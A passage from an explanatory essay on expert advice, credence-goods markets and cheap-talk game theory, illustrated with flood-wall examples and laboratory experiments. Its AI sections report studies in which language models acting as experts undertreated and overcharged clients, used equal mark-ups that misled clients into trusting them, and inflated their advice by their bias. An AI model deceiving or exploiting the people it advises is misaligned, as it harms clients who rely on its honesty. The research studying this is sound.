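The 96 students who traded without safeguards were part of a larger experiment, in which Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play sixteen versions of the market. The versions differed in whether they included liability, verifiability, a choice among competing experts, and the chance to recognise an expert from earlier rounds. Each student stayed in a group of four clients and four experts. In the simplest versions, the computer paired each client with a random, anonymous expert.

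| | No safeguards | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Big problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Small problems overcharged | 88% | Ruled out | 75% | Ruled out |
| Client's average earnings per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Theory predicted full trade and full efficiency in every column except the first. Results with liability came fairly close to that prediction. Verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency, and clients would again have earned more by not trading and collecting 1.6.

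Verifiability failed largely because experts set the wrong prices. Only about 4% of the price lists had equal mark-ups, while about 95% made the cheap remedy more profitable. The most common list charged 6 for the cheap remedy and 8 for the expensive one. This looks fair because honest treatment would split the gains equally, but the expert makes twice as much profit by undertreating.

Equal mark-ups did not work well either. In the few cases where experts posted them, they gave the full remedy to 40% of the clients who needed only the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues think envy may explain this. At prices of 4 and 8, an expert who treats a small problem honestly earns 2 while the client gains 6. If she gives him the full remedy, she still earns 2 but he gains only 2. She loses nothing by reducing his gain to match hers, which is the weakness of a scheme that relies on experts being indifferent.

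The experiment's design explains part of liability's success. The computer prevented liable experts from undertreating, so no client had to sue. Diagnosis was also free and always right, so experts had no reason to do more than necessary as a precaution. The result shows how well a market can work when undertreatment is impossible, but little about how close real courts can come to preventing it entirely.

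Verifiability still worked poorly when experts competed. When clients could choose among four experts, the market achieved 34% of the possible gains with verifiability, compared with 92% with liability. Competition lowered prices so far that liable experts earned less than they would have by not trading.

The 2006 survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer opens with the advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced part. After the experiment, Dulleck and colleagues concluded, "somewhat ironically", that this could not be an effective remedy. That conclusion may go too far, because the students could see which treatment they got but could not judge whether they needed it, whereas a motorist who knows what a worn brake pad looks like can learn something from the old one.

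### Language models as the experts

In Erlei's simulated markets, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both clients and experts, every client approached an expert under liability, but none did under verifiability.

Erlei also ran the market with human clients, who trusted AI experts less than human ones. Without safeguards, 66% of them approached a human expert, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI. Their caution was justified, because he had told the model to consider only the expert's earnings, and it always gave the cheap remedy and charged the high price. Fewer than a fifth of the human experts chose to overcharge. With liability, about 78% of clients approached the expert, whether it was human or AI.

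After the model had seen data from human markets, it changed its prices in the verifiable market from 4 and 7 to 4 and 8, which gave it the same mark-up on both remedies. The share of clients who approached it rose to 67%, the same as for human experts, but it gave all of them the cheaper remedy. The equal mark-ups had misled clients, who assumed that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating would be honest. That assumption was more accurate for human experts than for this model.

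In another part of the study, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective, and most did. They most often told it to maximise either their own earnings or the combined earnings of expert and client. When clients could see the objective, experts who had chosen combined earnings won most of the business, and the market became very efficient even without liability or verifiability. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden.

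Disclosure can replace liability because a model that maximises combined earnings will never undertreat. For a client with a big problem, the full remedy produces combined earnings of 4 (a value of 10 less a cost of 6), while the cheap one produces −2. The model may still overcharge, since overcharging leaves the total unchanged.

A follow-up, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), used a newer model, GPT-5.1, for both clients and experts. It simulated 600 single-round markets and others that lasted 16 rounds. In single rounds without safeguards, AI clients approached only the experts instructed to maximise combined earnings. Those experts treated clients honestly but charged so little that they lost money, which no real business could sustain.

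The AI clients chose experts by how high their prices were and ignored the gap between those prices. With verifiability, all of them approached experts that charged 4 and 7, although those prices made undertreatment more profitable, and all avoided experts that charged 5 and 9, although those prices did not. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all clients entered the market, but experts with no instruction to consider the client kept cheating. Among experts with no stated objective, verifiability lowered total earnings. Erlei and Meub found that the objective given to the experts mattered more than either verifiability or repeated dealing.

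### Making a disclosed objective believable

Clients in the experiment could rely on the stated objective because the researcher vouched for it. But a firm can tell customers that its AI adviser puts them first, whatever instructions it has given the adviser. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures credible.

An outside inspector would have to confirm that the firm has published the whole instruction, with no unpublished line that favours its own products. He would also have to confirm that the firm uses the same instruction for every client, even when nobody is checking. This is easier than judging the advice. A court can find out what instruction a firm gave its software even when it cannot yet tell whether a flood wall is the right height. A client may therefore be able to hold a firm liable for a false disclosure when he could never prove that the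 advice was bad.

Even a true disclosure may not predict what the model does. In Erlei's simulations, a model told to care only about fairness undertreated about half the big problems under verifiability. The GPT-5.1 experts given the same orders rarely undertreated, but they often gave clients more than they needed. An inspector would therefore also have to test the model on cases with known answers, and these tests would have the same limits as undercover tests of human experts.

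### Terms that voters cannot set

A council can sign a contract with its engineer, but voters have no contract with a minister who decides what the country spends on flood defences, or with the adviser who persuaded her. They cannot arrange equal mark-ups, because a minister who enjoys large budgets gains from every extra metre of flood wall, and nobody knows how much to deduct from her pay to offset that gain. They can separate diagnosis from treatment by asking a body that doesn't control the spending to estimate how much protection the country needs, but the minister may be free to ignore the estimate.

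Liability worked best in the laboratory, but it is the hardest protection to transfer to politics. It is unclear whom voters would sue, because the minister relied on her adviser, the adviser relied on an agency's figures, and parliament voted for the money. Harm is just as hard to establish. Voters whose government spent twice what it needed to on flood walls would have no damage to show a judge. After a flood, they would have to prove that a competent minister would have built higher walls.

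Timing is an even bigger problem, because the minister may die before a great flood tests the wall. A mechanic's warranty has the same weakness, though the delay is only months. Health maintenance organisations had to ask the government for relief from liability, but a government writes the liability law and can exempt itself unless a court or a constitution stops it.

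## Judging how much an interested adviser's words can convey

Voters who cannot write a contract have to rely on what their advisers tell them, and so does a client whose contract leaves the adviser with a stake in the answer. Much of that advice is cheap talk, which is free, non-binding and impossible to check. An engineer's statement that "the wall should be six metres high" is cheap talk, but forty years of river records are not, because another engineer could check them.

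Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the adviser has an interest in the answer. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course in game theory, traces their question to Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that talk works very differently between parties who want the same thing and parties who want opposite things. Most clients and advisers are somewhere in between.

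### Why the council cannot trust an exact height

Suppose the council knows only that the right height for its flood wall is between zero and ten metres, and considers every height in that range equally likely. The engineer knows the right height but wants the wall to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, her bias. (Earlier, *b* stood for the height the town gets.) The model uses a scale from 0 to 1, so four metres is 0.4. If *b* is 0.12 and the right height is four metres, she wants the town to build 5.2 metres.

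Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the wall height it gets and the height it wants, so missing by two metres is four times as bad as missing by one. A wall that is too high therefore hurts the town as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The council knows the engineer's bias, listens to her, and then builds the wall to whatever height it thinks best.

If the council builds whatever height the engineer names, she will say 5.2 metres when the right height is 4. If the council expects this and subtracts 1.2 metres from whatever she says, she will say 6.4, and the council will still build 5.2. No other correction works either. If the council could work out the exact height from her advice, she could give the advice she would give for a river that needed 1.2 metres more, and the council would again build 5.2.

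This argument depends on her being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example in which the right answer can take only four values, which on the wall's scale would be 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 metres. An engineer with a bias of 1.2 metres would then tell the exact truth. If the right height is 2.5 metres, she would like 3.7, which is closer to 2.5 than to 5, the next possible answer. If her bias were more than 1.25 metres, she would lie. Exact advice is therefore easier to believe when the possible answers are few and far apart, as when a mechanic says which of four parts has failed.

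### Why vague advice can be honest

When any height is possible, the engineer can still be believable if she says only "low" or "high". Suppose she says "low" when the right height is below 2.6 metres and "high" when it is above. A council that hears "low" knows only that the right height is between 0 and 2.6 metres, so it builds to 1.3 metres, the middle of that range. If it hears "high", it builds to 6.3 metres.

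The engineer can no longer add a little to the wall's height. If the right height is two metres, she would like 3.2. Saying "low" gets her a wall of 1.3 metres, 1.9 metres lower than she wants, and saying "high" gets her one of 6.3 metres, 3.1 metres higher than she wants, so she truthfully says "low". If the right height is three metres, she would like 4.2 and truthfully says "high". At exactly 2.6 metres she would like 3.8, which is 2.5 metres from either wall, so she is indifferent between the two words.

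The same reasoning gives the rule for any number of intervals. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the derivation before testing language models against it. Take two neighbouring intervals of lengths *L* and *M* that meet at height *t*. If the engineer names the lower one, the council builds its midpoint, *t* − *L*/2. If she names the upper one, the council builds *t* + *M*/2. An engineer whose right height is exactly *t* wants *t* + *b*, and she must be indifferent between the two, or she would misreport heights close to *t*. Her distance from the lower wall is *b* + *L*/2 and from the upper wall *M*/2 − *b*. Setting these equal gives

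*M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length *L*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. For *b* = 0.12, this expression is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so at most two intervals fit.

| Bias *b* | Bias in metres | Most intervals possible | Heights where they meet (metres) | Average squared error |
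|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.9, 3.3, 5.1, 7.4 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1, 1.8, 5.1 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.1, 3.5 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 2.5 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

Even a bias of ten centimetres reduces the engineer's advice to seven possible messages. Her advice is much more precise when she recommends a low wall. The lowest message narrows the right height to a range of 23 centimetres, while the highest narrows it only to a range of 2.6 metres. A recommendation against her own interest is more informative because she would rarely be tempted to make it falsely.

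Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form, for a wider class of preferences than the squared losses used here. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.

How much a biased adviser can convey depends on the size of her bias relative to the range of answers the client thinks possible. If the council had already narrowed the right height to between three and five metres, a bias of 1.2 metres would be 0.6 of the range, far above the limit of 0.25, and the same engineer could tell the council nothing. In this model, to learn anything, a well-informed client needs a less biased adviser than an ignorant one does.

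### What the vagueness costs

With a bias of 0.12, the two intervals have lengths 0.26 and 0.74. If the right height is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length *L* and the council builds the midpoint, the average squared error is *L*²/12. The right height falls in that interval with probability *L*, so each interval contributes *L*³/12. The total is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Without advice, the council would build five metres, and the average squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. One vague word from a biased engineer therefore removes more than half of the average squared error and reduces the typical miss (the square root of that average) from 2.9 metres to 1.9.

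The engineer would like walls 1.2 metres higher than the town needs, but her bias doesn't raise their average height, because the council allows for it when interpreting her words. The council builds 1.3 metres 26% of the time and 6.3 metres 74% of the time, which averages five metres, the same as the town's average need.

The vagueness hurts her too. Her average loss is 0.050, the council's 0.035 plus *b*². If she could bind herself to report the exact height, her loss would be only *b*², or 0.014. Like the expert in the closed market, she would gain from a promise of honesty that she cannot make believable. Letting her set the height would end the vagueness but add her 1.2 metres to every wall.

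### Babbling

All of this assumes that the council listens. Suppose it ignores the engineer and always builds five metres. She then has no reason to vary her advice and may as well say "seven metres" every time. If she does, the council is right to ignore her. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Economists call it babbling, and it exists whatever the engineer's bias, even if she wants exactly what the town wants.

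Once the bias reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium. Wolitzky adds that babbling is also the only equilibrium if the adviser prefers the same answer whatever the facts. For example, an engineer who wants the highest possible wall would say "high" about every river.

When several equilibria exist, the model does not determine which one the council and the engineer will reach. Wolitzky reports that Sobel and Crawford argued informally for the most informative one. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives a more formal argument. He lets the adviser send a second kind of message, in which lying makes her worse off. Under a standard test for implausible equilibria, the most informative one survives even when lying makes her only very slightly worse off, while babbling survives only if it is the only equilibrium. An engineer who feels slightly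 uncomfortable about lying may therefore be much more useful than one who feels no discomfort.

An adviser who always wants more can still be believable when she compares two things. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh about a seller with two products who wants to sell either one and doesn't care which. The customer learns nothing when she praises both, but can believe her when she says which is better. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both seller and customer better off. Similarly, an engineer who wants to pour as much concrete as possible could still say honestly which of two stretches of river bank needs the higher wall. Wolitzky warns that this kind of honesty may be fragile. If the engineer earned even slightly more on one stretch, she might name that stretch regardless of which needed the higher wall.

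### What people say and believe

Cheap talk is hard to study outside the laboratory because researchers can't observe how far an adviser's wishes differ from her client's. Cai and Wang therefore set the difference themselves in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003 working paper, published in a journal in 2006). Their experiment paired a sender with a receiver. The sender saw a number drawn at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver overshot it by a fixed amount (0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4).

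Theory predicts full honesty when that amount is 0.5, since the numbers are too far apart for the sender to gain from a small exaggeration. At 1.2 she can convey only whether the number is low (1 or 3) or high (5, 7 or 9). At 2 she can convey only whether it is 1, and at 4 she can convey nothing about it.

Senders conveyed less as their interests moved further from the receivers', but they still conveyed more than the theory predicts, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. When the difference in interests was 4, a message of "5" should have carried no information, so the true number behind it should have averaged 5. It averaged 3.25. The true number was 1 in 44% of these cases and 9 in 5%. A sender who saw a 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5, so many senders seem to have named the number they wanted chosen.

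Cai and Wang sorted about three-quarters of the players into types. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. More calculating senders named the number they wanted, and more calculating receivers subtracted the difference. Credulous receivers did very well with truthful senders but badly with calculating ones. Average earnings were close to the theory's prediction, although many players did not behave as it predicts. In one session of 31 rounds, the players showed no clear sign of moving towards equilibrium.

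Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found that players in Taiwan conveyed more information than equilibrium predicts. Behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version of the game with only three possible numbers. This suggests some of the extra honesty comes from players who haven't worked out how to exploit the game, and professional advisers have much longer to learn how.

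These experiments may have forced people to exaggerate, because a sender who can only name a number cannot easily say "somewhere above three". *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 people, mostly undergraduates. The true number was between −100 and 100, and senders wanted the receiver to overshoot it by 80 in the first 15 rounds and by 40 in the next 15. Some senders chose their message with a slider, while others could type whatever they liked.

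A shift of 80 is 0.4 of the range, so theory allows only babbling. A shift of 40 is 0.2 of the range, so one cut-off is possible, at −80. Receivers' choices followed the truth more closely with free text than with numbers (correlations of 0.64 and 0.47), even though free text should have made it easier to give the vague advice that theory predicts. Receivers improved only modestly, missing the true number by an average of 39 with text and 44 with numbers. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0 would have missed by about 50. Most of the extra earnings from free text went to the senders.

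These results give a client some reason to listen to a biased adviser even when, in theory, he shouldn't. But the stakes were low. Minozzi and Woon paid participants about $21 on average, including a show-up fee, and someone who won't lie for a few dollars might lie for a construction contract.

### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the adviser. Each prompt stated the true value as a number between 0 and 1, the model's bias, and the receiver's choice that would suit the model best. The model had to write one short message without an explanation. The researchers used the four biases in the table above, plus a bias of zero, and three wordings of the prompt. One wording was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed accurate and honest communication. With 200 true values for each combination of bias and wording,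 each model wrote 3,000 messages.

The original run covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The researchers collected 39,569 messages in total, including those from follow-up tests.

A score from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure) measured how much a receiver could learn from the messages. The original four models scored far above the theoretical maximum at every bias.

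| Bias | Most that theory allows | Four original models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

These models mostly stated the true value plus their bias instead of becoming vague. With a bias of 0.04, the fitted line was 0.035 plus 0.994 times the truth, so for a wall that should be four metres high, a typical message would have been about 4.3 metres. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. It changed the score by less than 0.04 compared with the honesty wording, and the direction of the change depended on how the researchers measured it.

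"Truthful" is a generous word for this behaviour. A client who knows the bias can subtract it and recover nearly the whole truth, but one who takes the number at face value gets almost exactly the wall the adviser wanted. Cai and Wang used the word "liars" for the calculating senders in their experiment, who also named the number they wanted.

The small effect of the payoff instruction need not conflict with the result from Erlei's simulated markets, where a model told to consider only the expert's earnings always cheated. In those markets, cheating always earned the expert the most once a client had come in. In the benchmark, a message affects the adviser's payoff only through the receiver's interpretation. The receiver was a statistical program (a decoder) that learned from each model's other messages how to correct them. Against such a receiver, the adviser does best by disclosing everything.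 With a bias of 0.12, the adviser loses 0.014 on average under full disclosure, compared with 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. A selfish adviser who understood the decoder would therefore have disclosed as much as an honest one, so the test cannot distinguish the two.

In a follow-up test, the researchers told the models only how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four original models never named a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often. At the smallest bias, the reasoning models had disclosed the truth before the hint, and switching to intervals lowered their payoff. So at least some models can work out how to be strategically vague, even if they aren't by default.

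The bias in these tests was also a number in the prompt. A company that trains a model to sell its products may produce a bias that nobody has written down and the model cannot report. The benchmark doesn't show whether such a model would add a steady amount to its answers, leave out inconvenient facts or do something else. Some models may not have understood the game. In a check on the original four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly stated what each side wanted in all 15 cases. Llama did so in only one and may have just been repeating the number it saw.

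The result also depends heavily on the decoder. A version that converted each message into a summary of its meaning could not read numbers properly. It gave the same messages an average score of 0.30, close to the 0.32 that theory allows, so the models would have seemed to confirm the theory. That decoder failed a check, set in advance, of whether it could recover the truth when the bias was zero, and the researchers' main results use a decoder that reads the number. They also found that their original method for counting intervals could never report more than two. To their credit, they published both problems, but the paper is a preprint, and other researchers have not yet repeated the work.

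### Estimating the bias

In both the model and the experiments, the client knows the adviser's bias. A real council has to estimate it, and can start with the engineer's contract. Suppose she earns *f* for each extra unit of height but also cares about getting the wall right, so that she loses *k* times the squared error. Her preferred height is then *f*/(2*k*) above the right one, and this difference is her bias. Doubling her commission or halving her concern for the result doubles the bias. The council can read *f* in the contract but has to guess *k* from how much a bad wall would hurt her pride, reputation or chances of future work. Even without knowing *k*, it can compare her bias under two different contracts.

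The council can also compare her past statements with what turned out to be true, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues did with the models. If she said the piles on three earlier jobs needed to go down eight, ten and seven metres, and the builders hit firm ground at seven, nine and six, she seems to add about a metre. This comparison doesn't show whether she was greedy, cautious or using a bad formula, but a council that only wants to correct her numbers may not need to know.

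Nobody ever learns the right height of the earlier walls, so the council can only use statements that somebody later checked. An engineer who knows that the builders will find the firm ground has a good reason to be accurate about it, but her bias about the height of the wall could be much larger.

An estimate of bias can also go out of date. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders sent messages to a receiver who did not know their preferences, and their exaggeration grew over time. An engineer who learns that the council subtracts a metre from her figures can add another metre to her next figure, so the council should not tell her what correction it uses.

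The council can instead ask a question that leaves less room for exaggeration, such as whether the right height is above or below 2.6 metres. Suppose it believes her bias is 1.2 metres when it is really 1.6, and it builds 1.3 or 6.3 metres depending on her answer. She will wrongly say "above" only when the right height is between 2.2 and 2.6 metres, which is 4% of the range. If she gave an exact figure and the council subtracted 1.2 metres, every wall would be 40 centimetres too high, but the typical miss with the above-or-below question is much larger, at about 1.9 metres. The exact figure is more useful as long as she always adds the same amount and does not react to the correction. If she is likely to react, the council should ask the vaguer question.

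## Comparing several advisers and weighing their reputations

A council that cannot work out one engineer's bias can ask a second engineer, or check how the first one's earlier advice turned out. Both are sensible, but the second engineer may share the first one's interests, and a dishonest engineer may have built a good record to exploit it later.

### Rivals who want the same thing

Suppose the council consults two engineers who both profit from concrete. Both know that the wall should be four metres high, but one would like it to be 1.2 metres higher and the other two metres higher. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a client who hears two perfectly informed experts one after the other. If both experts lean in the same direction, the client does no better than with one of them alone, because the second expert hears the first exaggerate and has no wish to correct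 her.

The council can do better by asking the engineers separately. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit Krishna and Morgan with the rule that the client follows the lower figure when two advisers report at the same time and both want more than the client does. If one engineer truthfully says four metres, the other gains nothing by saying five, because the town will still build four. If she says three, the town builds three, which she likes even less. So each may as well tell the truth if she expects the other to.

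But this honesty is fragile. Suppose both engineers say 5.2 metres. Neither can raise the wall by naming a higher figure, and neither wants to lower it, so exaggerating is as stable as telling the truth under the council's rule, and both engineers prefer it. They could settle on it without discussion if each learns what the other usually says.

The rule also assumes that the engineers know the right height. If each makes an honest error of about half a metre, the lower of their two estimates will be 28 centimetres too low on average. An honest engineer who realises this has a reason to raise her estimate.

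Agreement between engineers also adds little evidence unless they reached their answers independently. Suppose the council has no view on whether four metres is enough, and each engineer gets such questions right 80% of the time. If they work independently and agree, they have a 94% chance of being right. If both apply the same formula to the same records, they will always agree, and the chance is still 80%. Two copies of one AI model would be an extreme case of this dependence.

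### Rivals who want opposite things

Krishna and Morgan found that a second adviser does help if the two advisers lean in opposite directions. Suppose the contractor's engineer wants the wall 1.2 metres too high, and an engineer working for the taxpayers' association wants it 1.2 metres too low. The contractor's engineer speaks first. The taxpayers' engineer then accepts her figure or names a lower one, which the council adopts only if it is at least 2.4 metres below hers.

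The gap of 2.4 metres is twice his bias. If she truthfully says four metres, he would like 2.8. The highest figure he can successfully propose is 1.6, which is as far from 2.8 as four is, so he gains nothing by objecting. But if she says five, he can object with 2.6, which he much prefers. She would then get a wall of 2.6 metres when the truth would have got her four, so she tells the truth.

This threat does not work for every river. If the right height is one metre, the contractor's engineer can safely say 2.2, because her rival would have to propose a wall of less than zero metres. Krishna and Morgan prove that, in their model, two advisers who speak in turn cannot reveal the truth in every case.

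The council also has to know how biased the objector is. Suppose the taxpayers' engineer really wants the wall two metres too low. When his rival truthfully says four metres, he can gain by objecting and saying 1.6 metres, and the council will take his objection as proof that she lied.

Honest mistakes cause similar trouble. If the contractor's engineer sincerely says 4.5 metres and is wrong by half a metre, her rival can persuade the town to build only 2.1 metres high, barely half of what it needs. In a doctoral thesis on two imperfectly informed experts who speak in turn, Glynia (2022) shows that such errors rule out full honesty. Even partial honesty requires experts with opposite biases and a client who knows how error-prone they are.

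### Dividing the question

Many decisions have more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that in such cases two advisers can usually reveal everything they know, however large their biases.

Suppose the town needs a four-metre wall and a six-hectare basin upstream to hold floodwater, and an error of one hectare is as bad as an error of one metre. The contractor's engineer wants a five-metre wall and a seven-hectare basin. The farmers' engineer also wants a higher wall but less farmland under water, so he prefers a five-metre wall and a five-hectare basin.

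The council should ask the contractor's engineer only for the difference between the two numbers. The true difference is two, and her favourite plan has the same difference, so she has no reason to misstate it. The council should ask the farmers' engineer only for the total, since the true total and the total in his favourite plan are both ten. A difference of two and a total of ten give four metres and six hectares. The council would get the same answer if the engineers' biases were ten times as large.

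The method needs advisers whose biases point in different directions. The 2000 version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that, with squared losses and simultaneous reports, it is enough for the advisers' ideal points to be linearly independent. If both engineers wanted more of everything in equal measure, the council could still ask either one for the difference, but this method would not get it a truthful report of the total.

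Meyer and colleagues point out two ways the method fails. First, the client may be wrong about the direction of a bias. If the contractor's engineer secretly profits only from the wall, she will report a difference of one, and the town will build a 4.5-metre wall and a 5.5-hectare basin. Second, some plans may be impossible. If the two answers imply a basin larger than the valley, the council has to build something else, and one of the engineers may prefer that substitute to the right plan.

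Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the idea on 492 students in Taiwan. Senders knew which of four states was true (left or right, combined with up or down), and a receiver had to infer it from their messages. Every sender wanted the receiver to choose an action other than the one that was best for the receiver. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

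| Set-up | Receiver found the true state |
|---|---|
| One sender | 39% |
| Two senders, each free to recommend anything | 48% |
| Two senders, each limited to one dimension | 84% |

Adding a second sender therefore raised the success rate by only nine percentage points on its own. Most of the improvement came from preventing each sender from talking about the dimension on which he had a reason to mislead. When Lai and colleagues removed one of the four states, so that two reports could together point to an impossible state, the comparable success rate fell to 50%.

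The experiment was easier than a real consultation in one respect, because the researchers designed the payoffs and so knew which question each sender would answer honestly. A council has to work that out from the engineers' contracts and guess what the contracts don't show.

### What a clean record proves

An adviser's record may help with these problems, because the council can see what she did without knowing what she wanted, but it may not solve them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how advisers earn trust by being reliable, and when they benefit from exploiting it.

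Suppose 80% of engineers are friends, who want what is best for the town, and 20% are enemies, who gain whatever the town loses. The council needs advice on a small job today and a large one tomorrow. Good advice gains the town 1 today and 10 tomorrow, and bad advice loses it the same amounts. After each job the council finds out whether the advice was good.

| What an enemy does today | Her gain today | Her gain tomorrow | Total |
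|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1 | 0, because the council ignores her | 1 |
| Tells the truth | −1 | 10, because the council trusts her | 9 |

An enemy therefore tells the truth today, just as a friend does. Since the council would get good advice from either, it should still think there is an 80% chance that the engineer is a friend. It will probably follow her advice tomorrow, which is worth 6 on average, but one time in five it will lose 10.

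If the large job came first, an enemy would earn 10 by lying at once but end up with a loss of 9 if she were honest, so an engineer who gave good advice on that job would certainly be a friend. With these payoffs, an enemy lies today whenever today's stake is more than half of tomorrow's. Even repeated honesty at low stakes is therefore very weak evidence that an adviser will be honest when the stakes are high.

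This is a problem for the common advice to start small. A trial job exposes an enemy only if she expects little to follow from it. In the example, she will cheat on the small job if she thinks her chance of getting the large one is below 20%. A council that wants to learn from a trial should therefore not mention the flood wall until the trial is over.

In a study of how governments manage secret intelligence sources, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that advisers in reputation models usually build trust early and exploit it later. The change is less sudden when advisers make honest mistakes. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a model by Bénabou and Laroque in which an adviser's information is imperfect, so a lie can pass for an error. A bad adviser then sometimes tells the truth to build trust and sometimes lies to exploit it.

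This assumes that the client eventually learns whether the advice was good. A client who asks how high to build a flood wall does not learn this, so an adviser who is his enemy can recommend the wrong height every time without damaging her record.

### Honest advisers who shade the truth

Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser less useful. Morris gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. If she said what she thought, her government might discount her later advice.

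In his model, the adviser wants what the client wants, but the client suspects that she may be biased. Suppose the council thinks there is an 80% chance that its engineer is honest. An honest engineer's survey is right 90% of the time about whether the river needs a high or a low wall, and she reports what it shows. A biased engineer always says "high". The council later learns which answer was right and revises its opinion of the engineer.

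| What she said | What the river needed | Chance that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Either | 100% |
| High | High | 78% |
| High | Low | 29% |

Saying "high" damages an engineer's reputation even when she turns out to be right, and saying "low" improves it even when she is wrong. An honest engineer who expects to advise the town again therefore has some reason to say "low" when her survey shows "high".

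With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she would prefer to lie only if the next decision mattered about 42 times as much as today's. If the council had initially thought there was only a 50% chance that she was honest, 14 times would be enough. An honest adviser is therefore more likely to distort her advice when her client is suspicious. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

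He also finds that reputation makes biased advisers exaggerate less and helps clients find out who is biased. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, depending on the numbers, so he does not conclude that reputation is harmful on the whole.

#### Wanting to look competent

Advisers also want to seem clever, which can make them copy each other. Morris traces the point to a 1990 paper by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein on managers who say what is expected to protect their reputation for being smart. Scharfstein and Stein assume that competent people tend to see the same evidence, while incompetent people are wrong in different ways.

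Suppose half of all engineers are competent and always agree with each other, while the rest in effect toss a coin between "high" and "low". If two engineers agree, the chance that the second is competent rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. An engineer who hears a colleague say "high" before she speaks therefore has a reason to say "high" too, whatever her own survey shows. If the whole profession turns out to be wrong, she can also say that everyone made the same mistake.

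The same motive can make an adviser repeat what the client already thinks. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert who cares only about seeming well informed. Suppose the council is 90% sure that four metres is enough, and an engineer's survey, which is right 70% of the time, suggests that it isn't. The engineer should now put the chance that the town needs more at 21%, more than twice the council's estimate, and the council would want to know this. But she still thinks four metres is probably enough, so if the council will judge her by whether she was right, she will say that it is.

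Asking such an expert for more detail may not help. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that she can convey at most two messages, which roughly indicate the direction of her evidence but not its strength. When the client already holds a strong opinion, she cannot convey even that, so she cannot warn a client who is confident but wrong.

### Reputation in the laboratory

*Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) tested whether reputation keeps experts honest. The experiment used the same costs, values and 16 rounds as the market without safeguards, but clients could choose their expert. Some clients saw only their own past dealings with each expert, while others saw everyone's. Experts set their own prices in some groups, while in others the researchers fixed prices at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds and at 0 and 3 after that.

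The main experiment had 256 participants. These are the results for the first nine rounds:

| Prices | What clients saw | Big problems undertreated | Small problems overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Own dealings | 31% | 71% |
| Fixed | Everyone's dealings | 24% | 41% |
| Set by experts | Own dealings | 58% | 78% |
| Set by experts | Everyone's dealings | 63% | 87% |

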